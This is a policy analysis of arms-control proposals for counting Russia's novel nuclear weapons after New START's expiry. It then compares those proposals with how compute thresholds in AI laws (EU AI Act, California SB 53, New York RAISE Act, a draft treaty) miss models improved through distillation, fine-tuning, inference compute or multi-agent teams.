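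The United States made no matching promise. Yeaw rejected the Russian offer, calling New START a "bad deal". Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the US Navy had closed to comply with the treaty, and the work could begin from March 2026. DiNanno said in Geneva that the United States was ready to expand its forces "if directed by the President", as the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports.

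On 20 October Ryabkov said he saw no preconditions for resuming strategic stability talks with Washington. There was still no regular dialogue on arms control, only occasional meetings between senior officials at events such as the UN General Assembly, according to the state broadcaster Vesti's *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности* (2026).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November, in the first three-way summit of its kind. They issued a "Declaration toward Peace" reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The sentence goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a scathing Newsweek commentary.

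The leaders also promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation of nuclear weapons". Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. "Nuclear risks" is a broad enough term that the dialogue could cover hotlines and warnings of missile tests without ever addressing the number of weapons. That would suit China, which has consistently rejected three-way reductions. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

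Ryabkov played down the promise the next day. He said there were no grounds for talking about starting a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or with China as well, but that the summit might bring detailed discussion closer. The newspaper Kommersant's *Рябков: оснований продолжать диалог по контролю над ядерным оружием пока нет* (2026) adds that he thought it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone, since new kinds of weapons have appeared.

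Ryabkov probably meant non-nuclear weapons, since he argued that talks should cover more than nuclear ones. That would be close to Russia's position in 2011, when its parliament wanted the rules on new kinds of arms to include American conventional gliders. In February, DiNanno had wanted the next agreement to cover Russia's novel nuclear weapons. By November, each government was asking for a broader agreement than New START, but they had not scheduled talks on any agreement.

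## Proposals for counting such weapons in a later treaty

Counting Burevestnik or Poseidon under New START would have required an amendment, and the treaty has now expired, so they could only be counted under a later agreement. Some former officials and analysts have proposed defining the new vehicles, and others have proposed counting warheads regardless of what carries them. Others tried to cover more weapons under the 2010 text. A proposal should cover Avangard, Burevestnik and Poseidon, and ideally weapons not yet built. An uncrewed intercontinental bomber is a good test of that, because the word "manned" in New START would have excluded it.

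### New classes for gliders and torpedoes

The most detailed scheme is still the one that Vaddi and Acton published in October 2020. It starts from New START's text and leaves out shorter-range nuclear weapons, China's forces and American missile defences, because they thought that talks on everything would produce no treaty at all. It adds two classes to the central limits:

- An **intercontinental ground-launched boost-glide missile** is a land-based weapon with a range over 5,500 km that "sustains unpowered flight through the use of aerodynamic lift" over most of its path.
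- A **nuclear-powered torpedo** is "an unmanned, undersea, nuclear-powered weapon-delivery vehicle".

Both would count whether the warhead was nuclear or conventional.

Avangard would count whichever rocket carried it, including one that Russia had built for gliders and never flown with an ordinary warhead. Inspections would work as they do for ICBMs. However, the word "most" leaves a gap in the definitions. On a flight of just over 5,500 km, a glider like the American HTV-2 would neither coast nor glide for most of the way, so a missile that always flew like this would be neither ballistic nor boost-glide. The scheme's general clause on new kinds of weapon would have to cover it.

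A glider's range would be the greatest distance over the ground that the missile could cover without exceeding the highest speed reached in any test of its type. This definition suits verification because early-warning satellites can track a glider and measure its speed. However, a country could keep a glider's range under 5,500 km by testing it at low speed, then deploy it on a faster rocket. An HTV-2 that starts gliding at 4.5 km/s, for example, covers only about 3,200 km, less than half of its range at full speed. This loophole is small because few generals would want a weapon whose heat shield had never been tested at the speed it would reach in use.

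Adding an engine to a conventional glider would create a larger loophole, because the glider would then be a cruise missile, and the scheme exempts conventional cruise missiles of any range. Small thrusters that only turn the glider do not make it a powered vehicle.

Poseidon fits the torpedo definition exactly. Inspections would be simpler than for submarine missiles, because both sides could assume one warhead per torpedo. If the *Khabarovsk* has six tubes and carries two reloads, it would count as six launchers, eight torpedoes and eight warheads. Russia could easily fit eight warheads under a limit anywhere near 1,550. It would probably mind the inspections more than the count, especially inspections of the special-mission submarine *Belgorod*.

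### A ban on nuclear-powered cruise missiles

Vaddi and Acton would forbid each side to research, produce, flight-test or deploy nuclear-powered cruise missiles, which would ban Burevestnik rather than count it. They argued that Burevestnik added little to the other weapons Russia was already developing to evade missile defences, and that its tests endangered Russia's neighbours. Melamed and Rusten had asked a year earlier whether the risk of accidents justified banning some of the new weapons.

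The parties would verify the ban with satellites and other intelligence. Tests need launch sites and tracking aircraft, and a crash can release isotopes that other countries can detect. Research is much harder to police, because a small reactor on a test bench could have many purposes.

The ban was easier to propose in 2020 than it is now, because Russia would then have been giving up a missile that had repeatedly crashed in tests. Russia has since claimed a long successful flight and is building what is probably a base for the missile. Moscow would want something substantial in return for scrapping both, and the United States has no nuclear-powered missile to trade.

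### Counting new kinds automatically

New START's clause on new kinds of weapons only let a government raise a weapon for discussion. In *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, Weaver (2026) writes that the United States raised Burevestnik and Poseidon under the clause and that Russia refused to discuss counting them. Weaver, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gives no date and cites no document. The account is still firmer evidence that Washington used the clause than anything in the official public record.

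Vaddi and Acton would replace the clause with a four-part test. A new kind of strategic offensive arm is one that:

1. has strategic range
2. does not already count under the treaty
3. was not in deployment before the treaty entered into force
4. is not on an agreed list of exemptions

Any weapon that passes the test would count automatically. Its owner would have to report it when it first left the factory and say where it went. The treaty's commission would negotiate only the remaining details, such as exhibitions and inspections, and its decisions would bind both sides without further ratification.

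The uncrewed bomber passes all four parts if it can fly 10,000 km, so it would count. It is less clear how much it would count for, because the scheme seems to leave the counting rule to the commission. If the commission works by consensus, as New START's did, the owner could accept that the bomber counts and then block every number except the lowest. A default number in the treaty would prevent this.

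"Strategic range" also needs a definition for unfamiliar weapons. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit against satellites. Vaddi and Acton call a weapon strategic if it can attack the other side's homeland from where it is deployed. A bomb that can destroy satellites but cannot return through the atmosphere might not meet this definition. Deploying it in orbit would violate the Outer Space Treaty regardless.

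The third condition is meant to stop a government from using the clause to win an argument it lost during the negotiations. It seemed harmless in 2020 because neither Burevestnik nor Poseidon appeared close to entering service. The treaty would still cover Poseidon, because it would name that weapon's class. But if Russia rejected the ban on Burevestnik and deployed the missile in 2028, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists forecasts, a treaty that entered into force in 2029 would not cover it as a new kind. The negotiators would have to create a separate class for it.

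### The agreed lists

An agreed statement would give examples of what both sides did and did not regard as new kinds. Vaddi and Acton suggest these:

| New kinds, which would count | Not new kinds |
|---|---|
| Nuclear ground-launched cruise missiles of intercontinental range | Conventional cruise missiles |
| Air-launched ballistic or boost-glide missiles with a range over 4,500 km | Nuclear ground-launched cruise and ballistic missiles with a range under 5,500 km |
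| Nuclear boost-glide missiles launched from ships or submarines | Conventional boost-glide missiles launched from ships or submarines |
| | Ground-launched boost-glide missiles with a range under 5,500 km |

A separate rule would cover air-launched missiles like Kinzhal, whose ranges exceed 600 km but are too short for the list. Each side could put them only on heavy bombers that count or on tactical aircraft with a range under 2,000 km. Vaddi and Acton meant this to keep Kinzhal off the Tu-22M3. But their revised definition of a heavy bomber includes any bomber equipped for such missiles, so on a literal reading Russia could arm the Tu-22M3 with Kinzhal if it accepted that the aircraft would then count as a heavy bomber.

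The lists are mainly a compromise about conventional weapons. Russia wants the clause to cover them because it worries about conventional strikes on its nuclear forces. The United States fears that Russia would use a broad clause against American conventional weapons that do not threaten those forces. Under the compromise, conventional gliders of intercontinental range would count, but the shorter-range and sea-launched gliders that the United States is developing would not.

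Russia could rightly point out that this leaves American programmes almost untouched. A conventional glider launched from a submarine near the Russian coast does not need a range of 5,500 km to reach a silo. Vaddi and Acton propose a political commitment to transparency for such weapons, because neither the US nor the Russian navy has ever let inspectors onto its attack submarines or surface ships.

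American officials would also object that the lists are only examples, so a conventional weapon on neither list could be classed as a new kind. The US Navy's Orca is an uncrewed submarine designed to lay mines, with a reported range of about 12,000 km. It is not a torpedo under the definition because it is not nuclear-powered, but nothing on the right-hand side of the table exempts it. The Senate might also dislike letting the commission settle details without a Senate vote, a power it guarded carefully in 2010.

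When the treaty entered into force, each side would also declare every system in development that might become a new kind of strategic offensive arm during the treaty's life, and the year it expected to deploy each one. It would update the declaration every year. If New START had contained this rule, Russia might have had to disclose Poseidon in 2011, four years before the design sheet appeared on television. The rule would depend on honesty about secret programmes, and both defence ministries would resist it. Its main value is probably that leaving a weapon off the declaration would violate the treaty.

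### The warhead freeze of October 2020

Counting warheads instead of vehicles would make most of these definitions unnecessary. In August 2020 the Trump administration said it would consider a short extension of New START only if Russia accepted a framework that verifiably covered all nuclear warheads and could later include China. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election*, describe what followed in October:

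- **2 October:** Robert O'Brien, the US national security adviser, met his Russian counterpart, Nikolai Patrushev, in Geneva. O'Brien later said that Russia had seemed willing to extend the treaty and freeze all warheads together.
- **16 October:** Putin proposed an unconditional extension of at least a year and did not mention a freeze. O'Brien called this a "non-starter".
- **20 October:** Russia's foreign ministry offered a one-year extension and a one-year political commitment to freeze the number of warheads, provided that the United States made no additional demands.
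- **22 October:** Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had made two concessions and that Washington should now drop its demand for monitoring.

The two sides were closer than they had been all year, but they disagreed about verification. The State Department answered the Russian offer by asking for a "verifiable agreement" (Isachenkov and Lee, 2020). An American official told the Wall Street Journal that each side should declare all its warheads, deployed and stored, for weapons of every range. Monitors would not have to stand outside warhead plants until later, but Russia had to agree to technical talks about them.

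The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov had already rejected the return of inspectors to missile factories, where they had worked in the 1990s. Lavrov also refused to limit tactical warheads until the United States withdrew its own from Europe. Neither government had publicly defined the freeze by the time the talks stalled, so it is unclear how much Russia had conceded.

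### Finding a warhead without its launcher

A limit on all warheads would cover every nuclear weapon, whatever its delivery system. The warheads on Avangard, Burevestnik and Poseidon would each count as one, and so would a warhead stored in a bunker. Sixteen bombs for an uncrewed bomber would count as sixteen, a stricter rule than New START applied to crewed bombers.

But a limit on the total does not restrict which weapons a country deploys. *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* (Devyatkin 2026) cites a 2024 estimate of 4,380 Russian warheads, excluding retired ones. Under a freeze at that total, Russia could have armed all 32 planned Poseidons by giving up less than 1% of its other warheads. Conventionally armed gliders would not count, so a limit on warheads alone would suit the United States but would not address Russia's fear of a conventional strike on its silos.

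Inspection is the larger problem. Without a declared missile to start from, inspectors would have to check storage sites, confirm that an object in a container was a warhead without learning its design, and search for undeclared warheads.

Monitors at a factory gate would help track changes in the stock from production and dismantlement, but they could not establish its starting size. If Russia had declared 5% too few of those 4,380 warheads, about 220 would have gone uncounted however well the monitors worked. That is nearly seven times the planned number of Poseidons. A warhead is also much easier to hide than the missiles that inspectors watched for in the 1990s.

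Satellites could help with the counting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* suggests that each side open its silos and expose its reentry vehicles when the other's satellites pass overhead. The pictures would set an upper limit on the number of nuclear warheads, but could not distinguish them from decoys. The paper also suggests using radar satellites to detect unusual traffic at storage sites. This might reveal that something had moved, but it would not give a count of what was inside.

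Vaddi and Acton thought that agreeing on inspections for shorter-range warheads would take years, partly because inspectors would have to enter American and allied bases as well as Russian ones. They suggested starting with storage sites that hold no warheads, where inspectors would only have to confirm that there were none. This would be a modest step, but more realistic than the American demand of 2020.

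Calls for broader coverage have continued since New START expired. DiNanno wanted a new agreement to take account of all Russian nuclear weapons but did not explain how to count them. Kimball called for verifiable limits on nuclear weapons of every range and on strategic missile defences. Including missile defences would make the agreement more attractive to Russia but much less attractive to the United States.

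### Stretching the 2010 text

In August 2019, before the longer scheme, Vaddi had examined what New START could still do without an amendment. Apart from confirming that Avangard counted, the paper made two suggestions.

The first proposal was an exchange of notifications. Russia would report tests, production and deployment of its new strategic weapons through the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already handled treaty messages. The United States would do the same for any uncounted strategic weapon it developed later. The exchange would cover Burevestnik, Poseidon and an uncrewed bomber without limiting any of them. It would take little effort, and the two governments could still agree to it without a treaty. But each would have to tell the other about its most secret programmes, and could check the other's reports only with its own intelligence.

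The other suggestion was that the United States announce it would regard the Tu-22M3 bomber as subject to the treaty's limits if Russia tested the Kinzhal missile on it. Vaddi argued that the bomber and missile together could be a new kind of arm, because the bomber's range of nearly 7,000 km plus the missile's 3,000 km exceeds 8,000 km. Russia would certainly have objected that this sum counts part of the journey twice, and it probably does, since the Bulletin treats 3,000 km as the combined reach of aircraft and missile. According to Weaver, Russia has since fired conventional Kinzhals from the Tu-22M3 in Ukraine, so it has already gone beyond the testing that the warning was meant to cover.

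### Proposals around the treaty's expiry

Weaver opposed Putin's offer to keep the central limits for another year, but set out terms in case Trump wanted to accept it. Russia would have to restore inspections and data exchanges from 6 February 2026. It would also have to agree that the limits would cover Burevestnik, Poseidon and its submarines, and Tu-22M3 bombers able to launch Kinzhal, once these were deployed. Finally, it would have to agree to discuss the intermediate-range Oreshnik.

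These terms were less demanding on the new weapons than they appear, because Russia was not expected to deploy Burevestnik or Poseidon in 2026. Only the bombers would have raised its count that year. The inspections were a harder condition to meet because, as Devyatkin points out, inspectors need formal legal protection, which an informal promise between two presidents cannot provide. Russia would surely also have objected that the terms put no new limits on American weapons.

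Devyatkin proposes a successor treaty that would cover Burevestnik, Poseidon and Dark Eagle, an American conventional glider with a range of 3,500 km. Vaddi and Acton would exempt Dark Eagle because of its range. But Dark Eagle could reach Moscow from London, and Russia has no similar base near Washington, so Russia has some reason to call it strategic. The US Army would object to limits on a conventional weapon that it also wants for use against China. Devyatkin gives no definitions or counting rules, so it is hard to say how the trade would work.

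In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, Albertson (2026) proposes adding Russia's other strategic-range nuclear systems to New START's text. The two sides would exchange data on their entire arsenals and inspect storage sites to check the data. The treaty would have higher central limits than New START, or none, so that the United States could respond to China. Without limits, counting Poseidon would only provide information. That information might still be worth having, but Russia refused similar checks on its warheads in 2020.

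| Proposal | Burevestnik | Poseidon | Uncrewed nuclear bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi, 2019 | Notifications | Notifications | Notifications |
| Vaddi and Acton, 2020 | Banned | Counted | Counted, number unsettled |
| Limit on all warheads | Its warhead counts | Its warhead counts | Each bomb counts |
| Weaver | Counted once deployed | Counted once deployed | Not covered |
| Devyatkin | Limited, no rule given | Limited, no rule given | Not mentioned |
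| Albertson | Declared, perhaps limited | Declared, perhaps limited | Depends on the wording |

The table omits Avangard because all of these proposals would cover it on its present rocket. The proposals differ more in the last column. A treaty that names only the weapons of 2018 would list more weapons than New START but repeat its mistake. Of the proposals that deal with weapons nobody has built, the automatic clause looks easier to verify than a limit on every warhead, because inspectors would still have a vehicle to look for.

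Russian officials have mostly discussed what they would want in return. In 2019 Vladimir Leontiev of the foreign ministry suggested separate agreements for the new weapons, according to Devyatkin. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who had run the defence ministry's treaty department, said in 2020 that if the Americans wanted to include Poseidon, he would raise their "orbital drone". Buzhinsky's answer is probably the better guide to how Russia would negotiate, because counting a few dozen torpedoes would restrict Russia little, but it has no reason to agree to that without getting something in return.

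In return, Moscow would most like a limit on American missile defences, which Washington has refused to accept. Albertson proposes a more modest substitute: withdrawal clauses that would let Russia leave the treaty if the United States expanded its defences, and let the United States leave if China's arsenal kept growing. Because the United States plans to build the Golden Dome missile defence system and China is still expanding its arsenal, either Russia or the United States might soon have grounds to withdraw.

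## Definitions of AI models and how they age

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have to define what they cover, as New START did. Most of the recent ones use a compute threshold, which is a set amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is much easier to measure than danger, but a capable AI system can stay below the threshold, just as Poseidon could reach the United States without counting under New START.

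These models are neural networks, which consist of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means feeding the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusting the parameters so that it predicts them better. The computation this takes is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. At half its peak speed, a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, would need about 640 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's main threshold, while ten thousand of them would need a little over three weeks.

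### Where the lines are

The EU AI Act has two levels. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. There are exceptions above and below that threshold. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10²⁴ FLOP.

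The upper level is for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act puts a model there if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes this if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also put a general-purpose model below the threshold in the upper level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. New START gave neither government a comparable power over Poseidon.

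California's threshold is ten times higher. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model has broad training data, a general purpose and many possible uses. Developers must publish basic information about a frontier model when they release it, and those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

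New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses almost the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. No government has adopted the draft.

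| Rule | Line | Effect of crossing it | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publication and reporting duties | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties from January 2027 | The legislature |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition | A technical body, subject to vetoes |

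Other treaty proposals differ on where a ban should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Only four give a number, and these range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The thousandfold spread suggests that they are guesses. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, which is why they chose a low number.

### Better algorithms

A fixed threshold gets weaker as developers learn to do more with the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

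The average includes sudden jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

Developers keep spending more on training, so ordinary models now pass a threshold meant for exceptional ones. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. A single number cannot track both the most advanced models and a fixed level of danger. Raising the threshold would relieve the regulator of models that are no longer unusual, but it would also exempt models more capable than any that existed when the EU chose the number. Lowering it would cover more of the capable models but give the regulator more ordinary ones to oversee.

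### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the computation.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, measured the effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same existing model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved only 47%. The gap between the two methods is large, although one exam is a narrow test and AI systems have since moved far beyond it.

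Under the Commission's guidelines, developers need not count the computation used to train the teacher model, but they must count the computation used to generate the student's training data, including discarded examples, unless that data is publicly accessible.

New York's legislature had tried to close this gap. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The March amendment removed the clause, probably more to match California's law than because of any considered view on distillation. The clause would not have covered DeepSeek's student model anyway, because its teacher, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below New York's threshold.

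### Later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually for a particular skill. It can take very little compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model of 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Its score on the same mathematics exam rose from 8 to 17 questions out of 30. Part of the gain came from distillation, because a Google model had written the solutions, and part from making the model think for longer.

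At half the chips' peak speed, that run took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even the strict draft treaty would not require anyone to report it, since it is about 1/800 the size of the smallest run that needs approval. Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster the draft would let people keep outside monitored facilities.

Under the EU guidelines, a company's own fine-tuning counts towards its model's total training computation, no matter how long after release it happens. A different company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the modified version only if its own training used more than a third of the original computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If it can't find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations as the threshold.

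When California classifies a model, it adds the computing power used in the original training run to that used in any later modifications. But a "frontier developer" is someone who has themselves used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount. A small firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore seems not to have the developer's duties. New York defines a frontier developer the same way, though Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the RAISE Act applies to them.

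### More computation at the time of use

A model can also improve without further training. "Reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can pay for more steps or for many attempts at the same problem. In the *s1* experiment, making the model reason for longer raised its score from 50% to 57%. That is only two more correct answers, so the experiment illustrates the method but is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

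None of the four lines in the table counts computation used to answer users. Scher and colleagues see the growth of reasoning models as an early sign that large training runs may matter less in future. They warn that once simply running a model is dangerous, an agreement would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive inspection.

Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The higher limit is about the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Depending on how negotiators wrote it, such a limit could restrict running models as well as training them.

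### Many agents combined

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. Developers can divide a large task among several agents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that a team of one model directing several smaller ones beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own research test. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

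That was a company's test of its own product, on tasks that are easy to divide, but the legal point doesn't depend on the size of the gain. All of these rules classify models one at a time, so ten models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each do not count as one model above the EU's threshold. The Commission's guidelines add the totals together if a developer merges the parameters of several models into one, but they have no such rule for models that only send each other messages.

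### A model at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

For many language models, the Commission's guidelines accept a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4% below the EU's threshold.

The formula gives an estimate, and the guidelines allow an error of 30%. The true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁵, so a developer acting in good faith could exceed the threshold without knowing it. New START's test for a new type of missile, by contrast, depended on differences of 3%.

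Suppose someone spends another 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the model, about a tenth of the original amount. The result under EU rules depends on who spends it and how.

| What happens | Total under the guidelines | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The company stops after the first training run | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | Below the line |
| The company fine-tunes the model itself | 1.06 × 10²⁵ | Above the line, so it must notify the Commission |
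| A second company does the same fine-tuning | 1.06 × 10²⁵ for the model | The second company is below the one-third test |
| The company had spent the extra amount generating private training data | 1.06 × 10²⁵ | Above the line |
| The company had put that data on a public website | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | Below the line |

In the third row, the model could apparently be above the threshold without either company having to report it. The second company would need to use 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to become responsible for the modified model, and the first company did not do the extra work. In the last two rows, the same data produces the same model, and only its publication changes the result.

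Running the model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A short answer of 500 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A hundred attempts of 50,000 tokens each take 2 × 10¹⁸, ten thousand times as much. Running 10,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each would use as much computation in 18 months as the original training did. None of this would add to the legal total of 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

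After three years of threefold annual progress, the model would also match one that needed about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the older methods. That is above California's threshold, but the law would count only the computation actually used, which is less than a tenth of the threshold. The first training run would already have been illegal under the draft treaty.

### The first-filter defence

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend a limited role for the method. Training compute roughly tracks capability, developers know it before they start, and outsiders can check it. No other single measure has all these advantages. But Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold should only identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of each model should then determine which safeguards it needs.

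Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing compute thresholds shortsighted and expects them to fail. Small models often outperform older, much larger ones, and techniques applied after training can add a lot of ability for little computation. Hooker argues that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. A better threshold would change with the models released each year and be used alongside other measures of risk.

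Later documents accept much of the criticism but keep the thresholds. In July 2025 the Commission called training compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach for now, and left open the possibility of using benchmark tests later. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they chose computation because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

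The two positions overlap, since Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. The defence works best where somebody can act on models that the filter misses. The Commission can do so, but only once a scientific panel or its own staff notices the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give regulators no equivalent power. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous and need new legislation.

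### The four weapons and their nearest AI cases

Scher and colleagues themselves draw on arms control. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits, and the naval treaty of 1922 and START as precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have. They add that a precedent shows such a rule is feasible but doesn't show that it would work.

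They also warn that a treaty covering only machine learning might push researchers towards methods outside its definitions. Pollack similarly warned in 2010 that limits on one kind of weapon lead countries to build another. But they do not discuss Russia's new weapons, and the comparisons in this table are inferences from New START and the AI rules.

| Weapon | Position under New START | Nearest AI case |
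|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | A new model in an existing class | A larger successor to a covered language model |
| Avangard | Counted through its rocket | A fine-tuned version of a covered model |
| Poseidon | In no class at all | A specialised model, or a team of agents |
| Burevestnik | Its range had no sensible measure | A model that does most of its work at the time of use |

**Sarmat** is the easy case, comparable to a bigger language model trained by familiar methods. The company training such a model can't seriously dispute that the law covers it. The EU's rules apply earlier than New START's did, since a developer may have to notify the Commission before training begins, while New START did not count a missile until its owner deployed it.

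The comparison with Avangard applies while the covered model is still inside the new product, but not to distillation, because the student has its own parameters and the teacher's computation is not counted in the total. The student is more like a glider on a new rocket that has never carried an ordinary warhead. New York's deleted clause would have restored the link between student and teacher. Its removal resembles the 2010 decision to drop START's ban on air-launched ballistic missiles, after which nothing in New START covered Kinzhal.

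**Poseidon**'s closest counterpart may be a specialised model. Suppose that a company used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model only on genetic sequences, and that the model could help to design dangerous viruses. It might not be a "foundation model" under California law, because it lacks broad training data and a general purpose. The EU's power of designation covers only general-purpose models, so it might not apply either.

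The treaty's measure of range gave too high a figure for Burevestnik, but this did little harm because a working missile was above every threshold anyway. Legal definitions that measure AI models by training compute have a more dangerous flaw, because they understate the capability of models that get much of their ability from computation at the time of use.

### Years for a torpedo, months for a model

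Governments had a long time to prepare for Poseidon, which had been public knowledge for more than ten years when New START expired and still had no confirmed deployment. Reasoning models spread much faster. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had published a competitor and several small models distilled from it. People were using distilled models before New York passed its first definition.

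AI development is also harder to monitor from above. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that finding clusters of under 100 may be quite difficult. Satellite images can show a building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one.

Legislators have a large advantage over treaty negotiators because they don't need the consent of those they regulate. A developer cannot veto an EU regulation the way Russia could block any change to New START. Under the EU and California rules, a company whose model crosses the threshold also faces mostly tests and paperwork, so it has less reason to design around the threshold than it would under a treaty that banned the model.

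The threshold is also easier to change. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when technology makes this necessary, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but the legislature has to enact them. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a state office will issue yearly reports from 2028 that may recommend changes to the law. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

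The Commission has been slow to use its power. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Frequent changes can make planning harder for companies, which schedule training runs well in advance and want to know which rules will apply.

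The EU's underlying category changes over time even if the number stays the same, because the guidelines define high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day. A model that can help an amateur make a weapon could therefore leave the category as other models improve, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

Scher and colleagues are unusual in trying to stop the threshold from becoming outdated. Their draft would restrict research into better training methods and allow larger training runs to use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would interview researchers and read training code to enforce this. The remedy is drastic, and they call it "normally a bad idea", but their reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the computation needed to match a model at the draft's banned level would fall below the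 draft's monitoring threshold in a little over four years.
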